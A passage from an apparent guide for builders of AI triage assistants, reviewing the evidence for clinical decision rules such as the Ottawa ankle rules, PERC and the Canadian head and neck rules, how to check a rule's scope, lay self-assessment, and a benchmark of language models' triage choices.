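The strongest evidence comes from a trial that assigned hospitals at random, reported by Stiell, Clement and colleagues in *Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule*. It included 11,824 patients at 12 hospitals. At six of them, doctors had to fill in the rule's criteria, or give a reason for overriding it, before the hospital would process a request for neck imaging. The share of patients who had imaging fell from 61.7% to 53.3% at those hospitals and rose from 52.8% to 58.9% at the others. No patient had a missed fracture. The difference was still there a year after the researchers withdrew the forms and reminders. Budget cuts stopped them from measuring how long patients spent in the department.

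The same approach did not reduce CT scanning for head injuries. Stiell, Clement and colleagues (2010), in *A prospective cluster-randomized trial to implement the Canadian CT Head Rule*, again used 12 hospitals, with 4,531 patients. The rule caught all 88 important brain injuries for which doctors had filled in the form properly. The share of patients scanned rose from 62.8% to 76.2% at the hospitals that introduced the rule and from 67.5% to 74.1% at the others. The difference between the two increases could be due to chance.

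Part of the explanation is that doctors had little room to reduce scanning. The rule's validation had suggested that they could safely scan as few as 62.4% of these patients, and they were already scanning 62.8%. Doctors also ordered scans for 141 people who, under the rule, did not need them. The researchers suggest that in crowded departments a quick scan may seem easier than a careful examination.

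### Rules compared with a clinician's judgement

Morgenstern, an emergency physician, argues that most rules have never been tested against the doctor's judgement they would replace. Morgenstern cites a review by Schriger and colleagues of 131 studies of decision aids in a leading emergency medicine journal. Only 15 of the studies compared the aid with doctors' judgement, and the aid clearly did better in two. A second review, by Sanders and colleagues, covered 31 studies and found no rule that beat doctors on both sensitivity and specificity.

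One reason to expect this is that researchers usually start with findings that experienced doctors already consider and then discard most of those findings, so the rule uses less information than the doctor had. A rule can still outperform the doctor by weighing the remaining findings better, or by working as well at night as during the day.

The results differ by rule. For injuries, Morgenstern gives both measures in three comparisons:

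| Rule and study | Sensitivity, rule | Sensitivity, doctors | Specificity, rule | Specificity, doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa ankle rules, trainee doctors | 89% | 82% | 26% | 68% |
| Ottawa ankle rules, 80 children | 100% | 64% | 30% | 76% |
| Canadian C-Spine Rule | 100% | 92% | 44% | 54% |

In all three, the rule found more injuries and sent more uninjured people for imaging. The first row is the least favorable to the rule. With 1,000 patients and a prevalence of 15%, the rule would find about 10 more fractures than the trainees and cause about 357 more needless X-rays, or 34 for each extra fracture. That is worthwhile only for someone who thinks a missed fracture is at least 34 times as bad as a needless X-ray. The rule may not actually find more fractures, because the difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant.

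Other rules have done worse than doctors' own judgment on at least one measure. For children's head injuries, doctors matched the PECARN rule's sensitivity and ordered fewer scans. The Alvarado score caught 72% of appendicitis cases while doctors caught 93%, though the doctors were much less specific.

Whether a rule raises or lowers testing depends on how much testing was done before it. An American hospital scanned 21% of children with head injuries before it introduced the PECARN rule and 15% afterwards. At an Italian hospital, the rate was 7.3% before and 8.4% afterwards, which is no clear change. Morgenstern would therefore expect the rule to increase scanning in departments that already scan very few children.

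### When no clinician is present

The objection is much weaker when the alternative is blanket escalation. A specificity of 26% is well below a doctor's 68%, but blanket escalation has a specificity of zero. The doctor's judgement isn't available at home, and a language model's judgement is a doubtful substitute, because most of the tested models rarely recognised that someone could stay at home.

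Morgenstern's own compromise supports this use. Morgenstern won't use a validated rule that lacks impact studies to decide whether a patient needs a test, but accepts using it to decide against a test the doctor had already planned. An assistant that would otherwise escalate everyone is like that doctor, because the rule can only reduce the number of people the assistant escalates.

That is not true if the assistant already lets many people stay at home. The Ottawa rules flag 71% of the invented patients, and would flag about 68% if only 5% had a fracture. An assistant that now sends 60% of people with a twisted ankle to a doctor would probably send more after adopting the rules, so a builder should first measure how often the assistant sends people to a doctor.

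A negative result on a one-way rule clears a person, but a positive result isn't in itself a reason to test. Morgenstern says doctors often misuse one such rule, PERC. A healthy 51-year-old with obvious muscle pain in the chest fails it on age alone, and an assistant that treated this as a reason to escalate would be inventing a new rule. Morgenstern thinks nobody should use one-way rules until an impact study shows a benefit, because people predictably misread the positive result. Software can at least keep the two results separate, provided it has another way to decide what to do when the rule is positive.

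Part of the objection still stands, because doctors catch some of a rule's mistakes. In the eight-hospital trial, six of the 1,090 important fractures were in patients whom doctors had judged negative on the rules but X-rayed anyway, mostly because of severe swelling. An assistant that follows the rules strictly would send those six people home. Stiell's team also warns that the rules may be unreliable when someone is drunk, has another painful injury or has reduced feeling in the legs, and a doctor would usually notice these things without being told. An assistant has to ask about them, and it should escalate when swelling makes it impossible to feel the bone.

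No trial described here compared blanket escalation with a rule used by an AI assistant. The hospital trials make it plausible that a rule would reduce unnecessary visits, but they measured what doctors did with patients who had already arrived.

### What stands behind telephone triage protocols

Experts write telephone triage protocols, so there is no derivation study to check, but a protocol can still be accurate without one. Experts also wrote the HEART score, which estimates the risk of a heart attack or similar event in people with chest pain, and researchers tested it afterwards. In the first study, 2.5% of the patients it rated low-risk had such an event, and later studies found 1.0% and 1.7%. In a randomised trial, a modified version reduced the share of patients who had heart testing within 30 days from 69% to 57%.

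The RASP score, which doctors use to judge the risk of HIV after a needle injury, is at the other extreme, though it looks just as authoritative on a screen. Morgenstern had used it with many patients before looking for its origins, and found one paper, which explained how to use the score but not how it was created.

The Schmitt-Thompson protocols are reviewed, and they are revised every year, but this isn't even a narrow validation because it doesn't measure how many callers with an emergency a protocol would send to hospital. Heavy use of a system, such as NHS Pathways, doesn't show this either, because a caller wrongly told to stay at home may go to a hospital that never informs the call centre.

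To validate a protocol, researchers would have to follow up every caller, including those advised to stay at home, and judge all of them by the same standard. If they checked hospital records for the urgent callers and relied on complaints from the rest, they would introduce the differential verification that Ban's team warns about. For each protocol, they would also need about 100 callers with the condition, since good results for a chest pain protocol don't show that an ankle protocol works. For the 264 adult Schmitt-Thompson protocols, that comes to about 26,400 callers with a serious problem.

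A builder who licenses a protocol should ask the publisher for the protocol's sensitivity and specificity for each complaint, how researchers followed up callers who stayed at home, and whether they tested the current version. If there are no such figures, the protocol may still be the best choice for a complaint that has no validated rule, but the assistant shouldn't present its advice as having a known accuracy.

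## Checking that a rule covers the person who is asking

Researchers validate a rule for particular patients, settings, users, timing and outcome, and its published accuracy holds only within that scope. *The Nitty-Gritty of Clinical Decision Rules* (Carmelli, Grock and colleagues, 2018) lists applying a rule to the wrong patient or population among the main pitfalls for doctors. A doctor will often notice that a patient doesn't fit, but software will calculate a result from whatever answers it receives, so an assistant has to check the scope before it applies the rule.

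### The patient

Doctors use the Canadian CT Head Rule to decide which adults with a minor head injury need a scan. According to Radiopaedia's *Canadian CT head rule*, it applies to people who lost consciousness, became confused or have a gap in their memory. It excludes anyone who is under 16, has had a seizure, has a bleeding disorder or takes an anticoagulant, a drug such as warfarin that slows clotting. An assistant that never asks about medicines may use the rule to reassure someone on warfarin, even though the rule excludes them and they could have a fatal bleed inside the skull.

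*Use of the Canadian CT head rule for patients on anticoagulant/anti-platelet therapy* (2024) tested whether the rule could be extended to patients at one Swiss hospital who took anticoagulants or antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin. It compared 509 of these patients with 506 who took neither type of drug. Scans showed bleeding in 24 of the first group and 36 of the second, and the researchers concluded that doctors might use the rule for both groups. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because patients on neither drug entered the study only if they already met the rule's criteria for a scan. Only 122 of the patients on the drugs did not meet those criteria. One of them had a bleed, which is compatible with a true risk of up to about 4.5%. A larger study, which Veeva's *selective ct for anticoagulated head injured patients* lists with an estimated 4,000 participants, is due to test existing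 head injury rules in people on anticoagulants.

The sources also differ on whether the rule covers people who take aspirin. Radiopaedia lists only anticoagulants and bleeding disorders as exclusions, while the Swiss researchers write that the original study also left out people on antiplatelet drugs, which include aspirin. A developer should check the derivation paper to settle this, since about 19% of American adults were taking aspirin regularly in 2010.

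#### When the person doesn't know

An assistant can also go wrong when the answer to a scope question is unknown. *Applying the Canadian Head CT Criteria to Older Adults* (Kerr, Chown and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,303 people aged 65 or over who came to 11 emergency departments after a fall. Doctors recorded whether each patient had hit their head and whether they had lost consciousness, lost memory or become disoriented, answering "present", "absent" or "unclear". The researchers counted important bleeds inside the skull over the next 42 days.

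| What the doctor recorded | Patients | Important bleeds |
|---|---|---|
| Hit head, at least one of the three signs | 703 | 7.7% |
| Hit head, unclear whether any sign was present | 251 | 7.6% |
| Unclear whether they hit their head | 502 | 4.6% |
| Hit head, none of the signs | 1,204 | 2.5% |
| Did not hit head | 1,643 | 0.8% |

People who couldn't say whether they had blacked out were as likely to have a bleed as people who had blacked out. About 60% of the patients who couldn't say had dementia, and some of the others may have forgotten the fall because the injury was severe. An assistant that recorded "I don't remember" as "no" would put these patients in a group with a third of their risk.

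The rule did not apply to those 1,204 people because they had none of the signs it requires, so it did not clear them. About one in 40 of them (2.5%) had an important bleed.

#### A disputed group

NEXUS is a set of criteria for deciding who can go without neck imaging after an injury. Some doctors hesitate to use it for older adults. *Prospective Validation of Modified NEXUS Cervical Spine Injury Criteria* cites a 30-day death rate of 13% among older people with a broken neck, even when the spinal cord is unharmed. It also reports that NEXUS caught every injury among the older patients in its original validation, with a lower confidence limit of 97.1%. NEXUS therefore has direct evidence for older adults, which the head rule lacks for people on warfarin.

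The doubts are mostly about how subjective some criteria are, including those for judging whether a patient is fit to assess. An assistant that accepted a confused 85-year-old's "no" to a question about neck pain could miss a fracture that a doctor would have looked for. NEXUS also did worse when the team behind the competing Canadian C-Spine Rule applied it to their own data. It missed 10 of 148 important injuries, according to Vaillancourt, Charette and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of the safety of C-spine clearance by paramedics*.

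### The setting

As with ankle fractures, the risk of a lung clot after a negative PERC result depends on how common clots are, so PERC can be safe in one hospital and not in another. It is negative only if all eight of these are true:

- the person is under 50
- their pulse is below 100
- their blood oxygen is at least 95% without extra oxygen
- they are not coughing up blood
- they are not taking estrogen
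- they have never had a clot in a deep vein or the lungs
- they have not had surgery or an injury in the past four weeks that put them in hospital or on a breathing tube
- neither leg is more swollen than the other

Kline, Courtney and colleagues (2008), in *Prospective multicenter evaluation of the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria*, tested PERC on 8,138 patients in 13 emergency departments, 12 of them American. Within 45 days, doctors found a clot in 6.9% of all patients and in 1.2% of those with a negative PERC result. The negative likelihood ratio was 0.17.

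*The pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria (PERC) rule* (2010) applied PERC retrospectively to 1,675 patients in six European emergency departments, where clots were three times as common. Overall, 21.3% of the patients had a clot, as did 5.4% of those PERC cleared.

Most of that difference comes from prevalence. At 21.3%, the odds of a clot are 0.271. Multiplying by Kline's likelihood ratio of 0.17 gives odds of 0.046, so the risk would be 4.4% even if PERC worked as well as it did in America. The rest of the difference comes from the slightly worse ratio among the European patients, 0.21.

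| Share of patients with a clot | Risk after a negative result, ratio 0.17 | Risk after a negative result, ratio 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 6.9% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| 21.3% | 4.4% | 5.4% |

A negative PERC result leaves the risk below the 1.8% testing threshold only if prevalence is under about 10% with the better likelihood ratio, or under about 8% with the worse one.

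A rule's sensitivity can hide this problem completely. *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings* (Geersing, Takada and colleagues, 2022) pooled patient records from 23 studies and tested PERC on people whom another score, the Wells rule, had rated less likely to have a clot.

| | Came to the emergency department themselves | Referred by another doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Average prevalence of clots | 7% | 20% |
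| Sensitivity | 95.7% | 97.6% |
| Share of patients cleared | 21% | 10% |
| Clots among those cleared | 1.1% | 6.0% |

PERC missed a smaller share of the clots in the referred patients. But it cleared half as many people, and those it cleared were about five times as likely to have a clot. A builder who compared only the sensitivities would think PERC was safer for the referred patients.

People who ask an assistant about chest pain may well be less likely to have clots than emergency patients, which would make a negative result safer. But no one should assume so, because Geersing's team couldn't evaluate PERC in general practice, where most studies lacked oxygen readings. Kline and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the rule on its own patients before relying on it, and the same advice applies to an assistant.

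For ankles, some evidence comes from a milder setting. Heckman's *Prospective Evaluation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules* describes a study at a university sports clinic, where the researchers expected about 8% of patients to have a fracture, compared with 13 to 20% in emergency departments. The rules caught all 11 significant fractures among 210 patients. That is encouraging, but with only 11 fractures, the true sensitivity could still be as low as 72%.

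### The timing

The sports clinic study left out injuries more than ten days old and people who were returning about the same injury. By the twelfth day, a person with a fracture may have begun to walk on it, and the bone may hurt less when pressed, so a negative result would be weaker evidence against a fracture than it is on the first day. Stiell and colleagues also want patients to come back if they haven't improved after five to seven days, so a person whose ankle still hurts as much on the twelfth day should see a clinician whatever the rule's result.

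Heckman concludes that the rules don't apply to "repeat ankle injuries", which is broader than the study's exclusion. The study excluded people who came back about the same sprain, but not people with a new sprain in an ankle they had hurt years before, and an assistant needn't exclude that second group either.

People can also ask too early. In the Swiss head injury study, a 74-year-old woman on aspirin fell and hit the back of her head. She was fully alert when she reached the hospital half an hour later. A scan 50 minutes after the fall showed bleeding, and half an hour after that she was confused and didn't recognise her son. She needed surgery. The head rule uses a patient's alertness two hours after the injury, so a normal result at 30 minutes doesn't satisfy it. (The researchers classed her as not meeting the rule's criteria for a scan, although Kerr and colleagues write that the rule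 calls for one in older adults with a head injury. The two teams may have applied it differently.)

An assistant will often hear from people within minutes of an accident. It should record the time of the injury and treat any finding that is assessed two hours after the injury as unknown until then. It shouldn't tell someone with a possible bleed to wait at home for the answer.

### The outcome

The Ottawa rules cover only fractures, so someone with a torn Achilles tendon can test negative. Suppose a man feels a snap at the back of his ankle while playing squash, has no tenderness over the bones and can limp four steps. If the assistant tells him to rest at home because the result was negative, his treatment may be delayed.

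The same mistake is more dangerous with chest pain. A negative PERC result applies only to clots, so it doesn't help determine whether a 45-year-old with a tight chest is having a heart attack. An assistant should name the condition the rule makes unlikely, then check separately for other serious causes of the same symptom.

### Who applies the rule

Researchers ran separate studies before letting nurses and paramedics use rules made for doctors, even though both groups examine patients for a living.

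*Can nurses appropriately interpret the Ottawa Ankle Rule?* compared triage nurses and emergency doctors who were trained in the rules and assessed the same 103 adults without seeing each other's findings. Both groups had a sensitivity of 92% for the 27 fractures. The nurses' specificity was 36% and the doctors' was 47%, so nurses would have sent more people for needless X-rays. Agreement between the two groups was moderate, with a kappa of 0.44 for the overall result, below the 0.6 that Stiell's group required for each finding.

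Kappa was 0.21 for tenderness of the navicular, which is hard to locate. Two trained people who saw the same patient with ankle pain also often disagreed on whether the patient could bear weight (kappa 0.32), which is more surprising because that looks like the easiest item to collect by text. The study included only 27 fractures, too few to show that nurses are as safe as doctors.

Paramedics did better with the Canadian C-Spine Rule. In a validation study by Vaillancourt and colleagues, paramedics took a two-hour online course and a practical session, then used the rule to assess patients with possible neck injuries. They kept immobilising everyone as usual, so a mistake with the rule could not hurt anybody. Of the 1,949 patients with known outcomes, 12 had an important injury. The paramedics identified all 12, but the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 74% to 100%.

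The paramedics misapplied the rule in 16.4% of cases, always by being too cautious. They called an accident dangerous when it didn't meet the rule's definition, or they didn't ask the patient to turn their neck. Despite the good result, the researchers planned a further study of 3,000 patients in which paramedics would act on the rule, rather than putting it straight into routine use. They ran a separate programme for triage nurses.

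Someone using an assistant has had neither the course nor the practical session, so we need separate evidence on whether people can apply a rule to themselves, and neither of these studies provides it.

### What a positive result means

A two-way rule gives a recommendation whether the result is positive or negative. In a guide for medical students, Chamberlain gives the example of the Ottawa ankle rules, which recommend an X-ray if the result is positive and no X-ray if it is negative. A one-way rule such as PERC gives a recommendation only when the result is negative.

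Published summaries can obscure the difference. According to the review *Recent advances in understanding, diagnosing and treating venous thrombosis*, patients with even one positive item "require further evaluation with D-dimer testing or diagnostic imaging". D-dimer is a blood test for traces of a dissolving clot. The Hospitalist warns that using one-way rules this way leads to tests that doctors would not otherwise have ordered.

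The effect can be large. Suppose 1,000 people describe chest pain that is plainly from a strained muscle, and 400 of them are 50 or older. A doctor would look for a clot in very few. An assistant that escalated every positive PERC result would send in at least those 400, because of their age alone. Many would then need a scan, since D-dimer is often raised in people without a clot. In Kline's study, 46% of the D-dimer tests were positive, but only 6.9% of the patients had a clot.

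Some rules are not clearly one-way or two-way. Carmelli and colleagues class the PECARN head injury rule for children as two-way, but it has a middle group for whom observation is an alternative to a scan. Australian and New Zealand researchers estimated the effect of scanning that group too. *Accuracy of Clinician Practice Compared With Three Head Injury Decision Rules* (Babl, Oakley and colleagues, 2018) reports that doctors scanned 8.3% of 18,913 children with mild head injuries and picked up 158 of the 160 important brain injuries. An earlier summary of the study, *Accuracy of physician practice as compared with PECARN, CATCH and CHALICE* (Lyttle, Borland and colleagues), projected that scanning every child with a positive result, including the middle group, would raise the rate to 41.4% in those under two and 48.5% in older children. That is more than 6,000 extra scans to find at most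 two more injuries. The researchers considered it unlikely that a hospital would scan all these children, but software would recommend exactly that if a developer coded "positive" as "scan".

After a positive result on a one-way rule, the assistant should make the decision it would have made without the rule. If a triage protocol would have let the person stay at home, a positive PERC result is no reason to change that.

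### Extending a rule to children

Researchers can widen a rule's scope by validating it on the people it originally excluded. The Ottawa group derived the ankle rules from adults. Children are harder to examine and may not describe their pain reliably, and the walking item can't be applied to a child who couldn't walk before the injury.

Other teams therefore tested the rules on children. De Carvalho, Marcolino and Daleffe (2025), in *A Reliable Clinical Instrument to Detect Fractures in Children and Adolescents*, cite a validation by Plint and colleagues that found a sensitivity of 100% in 667 young patients. They also cite a meta-analysis by Dowling and colleagues of 3,130 children, 671 of whom had a fracture. This is a proper extension of the rules because several studies tested them on new patients from the group in question and included enough fractures for misses to show up.

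The 2025 study adds much less than it appears to. De Carvalho's team reviewed the records of 144 Brazilian patients aged 2 to 16 who had X-rays after twisting an ankle. All 29 with a fracture had at least one Ottawa finding, and the team reported a sensitivity of 100% (confidence interval 96.2% to 100%).

That interval is too narrow. With 2.5% left at each end, 29 fractures and no misses give an exact lower limit of 0.025^(1/29), or 88.1%. A lower limit of 96.2% would take about 95 fractures. The number 29 isn't a misprint, because it fits the figures for individual findings, such as the walking test's sensitivity of 82.8% (24 out of 29).

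So the study's results are consistent with the rules missing almost 12% of children's fractures. The researchers also relied on doctors' notes and excluded records too incomplete to apply the rules. Their conclusion that doctors can use the rules "without concerns of missing significant fractures" depends on the earlier studies. Those studies justify extending the rules to children whom a clinician examines, but they don't cover a parent pressing on a six-year-old's ankle while reading instructions from a phone.

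### The missing clinician

Many of the conditions for using a rule do not appear in its list of items, because a doctor has already applied them. In Kline's study, doctors estimated each patient's chance of a clot before any test results came back, as below 15%, 15 to 40%, or above 40%. The actual rates in those groups were 3.0%, 10.4% and 31.1%, so the doctors had already sorted their patients well by risk.

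PERC was negative in 1,952 patients. Doctors had also put the risk below 15% in 1,666 of them, and 15 of those (0.9%) had a clot. For the other 286, doctors had put the risk at 15% or higher. Nine of them (3.1%) had a clot, well above the 1.8% threshold. An assistant that asked only the eight PERC questions would clear all 286.

The evidence that PERC is safe in practice depends on the same judgement. The French trial that tested it in 14 emergency departments enrolled only patients whose doctors thought a clot less than 15% likely, according to *The Pulmonary Embolism Rule-out Criteria in Low-risk Patients*.

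A builder might replace the doctor's estimate with a score. Geersing's results offer some support for this. Among people who came to the emergency department themselves, PERC missed clots in 1.1% of those it cleared after a low Wells score, about the same as the 0.9% after a doctor's low estimate. But one item in the Wells score is a doctor's judgement of whether a clot is the most likely diagnosis. The substitute failed in the European study, which used the revised Geneva score. Among patients with a low score and a negative PERC result, 6.4% had a clot, no better than the 5.4% for PERC alone.

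A language model could also produce an estimate, but none of these studies tested one in that role. Until somebody does, an assistant shouldn't use PERC to tell a person with new chest pain or breathlessness that they don't need to be seen.

### A scope record

A developer can write each rule's scope down as a record that the software checks before it runs the rule. Some entries need an answer from every user. Others describe the product as a whole, and the builder can settle them once, before release. For the Ottawa ankle rules, the record might look like this:

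| Field | Entry | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Refined rules of 1993, in the original wording | Before release |
| Patient | Adult; alert, sober and able to follow instructions; normal feeling in the legs; no other painful injury | Every conversation |
| Complaint | Pain near the malleoli or in the midfoot after an injury; swelling does not hide the bone | Every conversation |
| Timing | Injury no more than ten days old; not a return visit for the same injury | Every conversation |
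| Setting | Emergency departments and a sports clinic, with roughly 8 to 20% having a fracture | Before release, then from follow-up of users |
| User | Trained clinicians | Before release |
| Outcome | Significant fracture of the ankle or midfoot; not tendon or ligament injuries | Before release, and in the wording of the advice |
| Direction | Two-way | Before release |

Children need a separate record, which adds the condition that the child could walk before the injury. For PERC, the patient field would have to include "a clinician has judged a clot less than 15% likely", which an assistant working alone could never mark as met.

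Anyone who examines their own ankle does not match the intended user recorded for the rule. A builder who applies the rule anyway is extending it, and needs evidence that people can collect the findings themselves.

Each check should have three possible answers: met, not met and unknown. The assistant runs the rule only if every check is met. Otherwise the rule has no result for this person, and the software should record that as "not applicable". Recording it as negative would reassure people whom nobody has studied, and recording it as positive would escalate them all for no medical reason. What the assistant does next depends on which check failed and how bad a miss would be:

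| What the person reports | Check that fails | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Hit their head, takes warfarin | Patient | Send them to an emergency department |
| Aged 80, fell, can't remember whether they blacked out | Patient (unknown) | Send them to an emergency department |
| Twisted an ankle 12 days ago, no better | Timing | Suggest an appointment in the next day or two |
| Twisted an ankle five minutes ago, hasn't tried to stand | Timing | Check for red flags, then ask again within the hour |
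| Felt a snap at the back of the ankle | Outcome | Use a triage protocol that covers tendon injuries |
| New chest pain, all eight PERC items negative | Patient (no clinician's estimate) | Ignore PERC and use a chest pain protocol |

If another rule covers the person, the assistant can switch to it after checking the evidence that it has been validated. Kerr and colleagues, for example, mention a Falls Decision Rule made for older adults, but researchers have only derived it so far, not validated it, so the assistant can't yet use it to clear anyone.

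The builder should also count how often each check fails. If one check excludes most users and the assistant always tells excluded users to see a doctor, it has returned to blanket escalation and is asking more questions first.

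## Getting the findings a rule needs from a conversation

To apply the Ottawa ankle rules at home, people have to press on their own bones and judge their own walking. *Can patients apply the Ottawa ankle rules to themselves?* (Blackham, Claridge and Benger, 2008) tested how well they do this. At an emergency department in Bristol, 50 patients aged 16 to 63 who had hurt an ankle in the past 48 hours read an information sheet, examined themselves and filled in a questionnaire with pictures. A clinician who hadn't seen their answers then examined each patient.

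All 50 patients tested positive when they examined themselves, compared with 45 when a clinician examined them. Self-examination therefore caught all seven patients with fractures but cleared nobody, which is the same result as blanket escalation.

### What patients got right and wrong about their ankles

| Finding | Patient and clinician agreed | Disagreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 17 | 33 | −0.32 |
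| Tender outer malleolus | 39 | 11 | 0.56 |
| Tender inner malleolus | 37 | 13 | 0.45 |
| Tender navicular | 44 | 6 | 0.71 |
| Tender base of the fifth metatarsal | 35 | 15 | 0.24 |

Only the navicular reached the kappa of 0.6 that Stiell's group required, which is odd because trained nurses and doctors agreed poorly about the same bone (kappa 0.21). Both studies were small, so a builder shouldn't assume that the navicular is easier to assess than the others.

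For walking, kappa was clearly below zero (the confidence interval runs from −0.59 to −0.06). Careless answers would give a kappa near zero, so this result suggests that patients and clinicians were answering different questions. Patients weren't simply exaggerating, since the disagreements split 18 to 15. The paper labels the item "Walk immediately/in ED?", which combines two occasions. Someone who couldn't walk at first but can now might fairly answer yes or no. An assistant should ask about the two occasions separately.

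Each tenderness check adds a chance of a false alarm. Patients reported pain at 4 of the 22 outer malleoli that clinicians found painless, 11 of 37 inner malleoli, 2 of 34 naviculars and 9 of 38 fifth metatarsals, and one tender point can be enough for an X-ray. If these errors were independent, someone with no tenderness at any of the four points would have only a 41% chance of reporting none. Someone whose pain is only around the malleoli needs just the two malleolar checks, which raises the chance to 57%. So the assistant should first find out where it hurts, then skip the bones that the rules don't require checking for pain in that area.

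Missing real tenderness is more dangerous than reporting it falsely. Patients felt no pain at 7 of the 28 outer malleoli and 6 of the 12 fifth metatarsals that clinicians found tender. This did no harm in Bristol because every patient was positive on another criterion. Better coaching might reduce the false alarms, but then there might be no other positive finding to make up for a miss.

Blackham and colleagues concluded that publicising the rules was unlikely to reduce demand and might increase it. Their study does show that a leaflet isn't enough, but their evidence about demand is weak. They used a small convenience sample, and they told patients that clinicians use the rules to decide on X-rays, which may have encouraged people to report findings. The clinicians also found 90% of the patients positive, which left only five people whose own answers could have correctly cleared them, and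 one of those had a ruptured Achilles tendon. The patients' answers cleared none of the five, but with so few people, patients might still clear themselves up to 45% as often as a clinician would.

### Which findings a person can supply

Findings differ in how much help a person needs to supply them:

| | Examples | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| A person can report it | Age, medicines, time of injury, fever, cough, whether they walked after the injury | Ask directly |
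| A person can check it with coaching | Tenderness of a particular bone, walking four steps now, redness or pus in the throat | Explain how, show a picture, and accept "not sure" |
| A person can't supply it | ECG, blood count, a clinician's estimate of risk | Leave the rule alone unless someone else supplies the finding |

Sore throats show the difference between the first two rows. Lown, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Internet Tool to Support Self-Assessment and Self-Swabbing of Sore Throat*, asked 33 adults and the parents of 12 children to collect the items for two scores that doctors use. People had little trouble with fever and cough, but nine weren't sure whether the throat was very red or swollen, and 12 weren't sure about painful lymph nodes.

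Many of those who did answer reported inflammation that doctors didn't see. In the 18 cases with a usable photograph, people recognised all three throats that doctors judged inflamed, but also reported inflammation in 8 of the other 15. Most adults (26 of 32) were confident they had done the assessment correctly, so asking "are you sure?" wouldn't have caught these mistakes.

### Rules and protocols made for lay answers

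Instead of coaching people through an examination, researchers can build a rule that doesn't need one. Fine, Nizet and Mandl (2013), in *Participatory Medicine*, did this for strep throat, a bacterial infection that doctors often treat with antibiotics. Doctors' usual Centor score counts fever, absence of cough, swollen neck glands and pus on the tonsils. The "home score" drops the glands and the pus, and adds age and the share of recent local throat tests that were positive:

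score = 100 / (1 + exp(2.05 + 0.44f + 0.27c − 3.60r + 0.0002 × age))

Here f is −1 with a fever and 1 without, c is 1 with a cough and −1 without, and r is the share of sore-throat patients in the area who tested positive in the past 14 days. The score is the estimated percentage chance of strep. A 41-year-old with a fever and a cough scores 23 when r is 0.19, and 31 when r is 0.30. Using r partly makes up for the missing examination, and the user doesn't have to supply this figure.

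The researchers derived and tested the score on 71,776 people aged 15 or over at a chain of walk-in clinics, of whom 24% had strep. They estimated that if people scoring below 10 stayed at home, Americans would make 230,000 fewer visits a year and 8,500 more cases would go untreated, or 27 fewer visits for each additional untreated case. With a cut-off of 15, the figures are 780,000 visits and 61,000 cases, or about 13 visits per case.

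The lower cut-off clears very few people. By the formula, someone in practice scores below 10 only if they have a cough, have no fever, and live where fewer than about 16% of recent tests were positive. Its specificity was 4% in the derivation patients and 1% in the validation patients. About one in ten of the people it cleared still had strep, which is tolerable only because most people recover without treatment and serious complications are rare in adults.

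Clinic staff recorded the fevers and coughs, so the study doesn't show how the score works on answers typed at home. The score also depended on local test data that nobody was publishing in real time. It needs safety-netting too. In a commentary on the study, Centor (2013) says patients should come back if fever, shaking chills, sweats or swelling on one side of the neck get worse.

#### Vague questions about children with flu

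SORT for Kids, an online questionnaire for parents, shows the effect vague questions can have. A working group set up by two American health bodies developed it from official clinical guidance during the 2009 flu pandemic, so it is a triage protocol rather than a decision rule. *Feasibility of web-based self-triage by parents of children with influenza-like illness* (2012) reports a trial with 294 parents and carers who had already brought a child to one of two emergency departments. The tool flagged 14 of the 15 children who needed emergency care, a sensitivity of 93% (confidence interval 68% to 99.8%).

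However, the tool cleared only 35 of the 271 children who didn't need to be there, according to MDedge's *Pediatric influenza triage tool shows poor specificity*. This was mainly because parents said the child was "fussy or cranky", much sleepier than usual or confused, or hadn't urinated in eight hours. Most children with flu are fussy, so a yes to that question does little to identify those in danger. Asking whether the child settles when held might identify them better, though someone would have to test it. The researchers thought releasing the tool could have sent more children to emergency departments.

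Parents still liked it. They finished in about four minutes, and 90% found it very easy to understand, so a builder who measured only ease of use would have released it.

Lay answers don't always produce such low specificity. In *Patients’ self-triage for unscheduled urgent care*, 15 people entered 750 cases into a Belgian self-triage platform, which separated emergency from primary care with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 69%. But each person entered 50 cases, so they were probably not doing the harder task of describing their own symptoms.

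### Whether models ask

Language models often give advice before they have the facts they need to choose it. In *CARE-BENCH*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) built 500 cases from medical dialogues and patients' questions to doctors, and revealed each case in up to three stages. At every stage, the right response was one of four actions: ask for more information, advise self-care, recommend a routine visit, or recommend urgent care. They tested 11 models on 269 stages held back from development.

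Asking was the right action in 74 of those stages. Without special instructions, the models asked 19.0% of the time. A short prompt telling them to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. The usual mistake, recommending a routine visit too early, also rose with the prompt, from 35% to 42% of these responses.

Some of the other responses did contain questions. In one of the paper's examples, someone writes only that they feel dizzy and asks what to do. ChatGPT-5.5 told them to sit down, sip water and eat something light. It then listed about a dozen signs that would justify calling 911, explained common causes, and finished by asking whether the room was spinning and whether they could walk steadily. The questions are good, but a dizzy person may stop reading before reaching them. They should come first, because one-sided weakness would make this an emergency, while dizziness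 that passes quickly after a skipped meal might need only self-care.

The benchmark may also understate how often models ask questions, because it limited responses to 300 tokens (roughly 225 words), which can cut off questions at the end. The limit may have affected 14% of the responses given without the prompt. GPT-5.5 classified the responses, and two human reviewers agreed with it on 95% and 85% of a sample.

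With the short prompt, models that missed fewer urgent cases mostly recommended more needless care:

| Model | Urgent cases not sent to urgent care | Care recommended when it wasn't needed, or before the model should have chosen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.7% | 48.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.3% | 14.6% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 56.9% | 44.7% |

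HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, did worse than Claude Haiku 4.5 on both measures, so choosing a model doesn't always mean trading one kind of error for the other. There were 51 urgent stages, so GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 differ by just two cases. The last column also includes people who should have been asked another question first, and some of them may have needed a doctor in the end.

#### Asking the wrong questions

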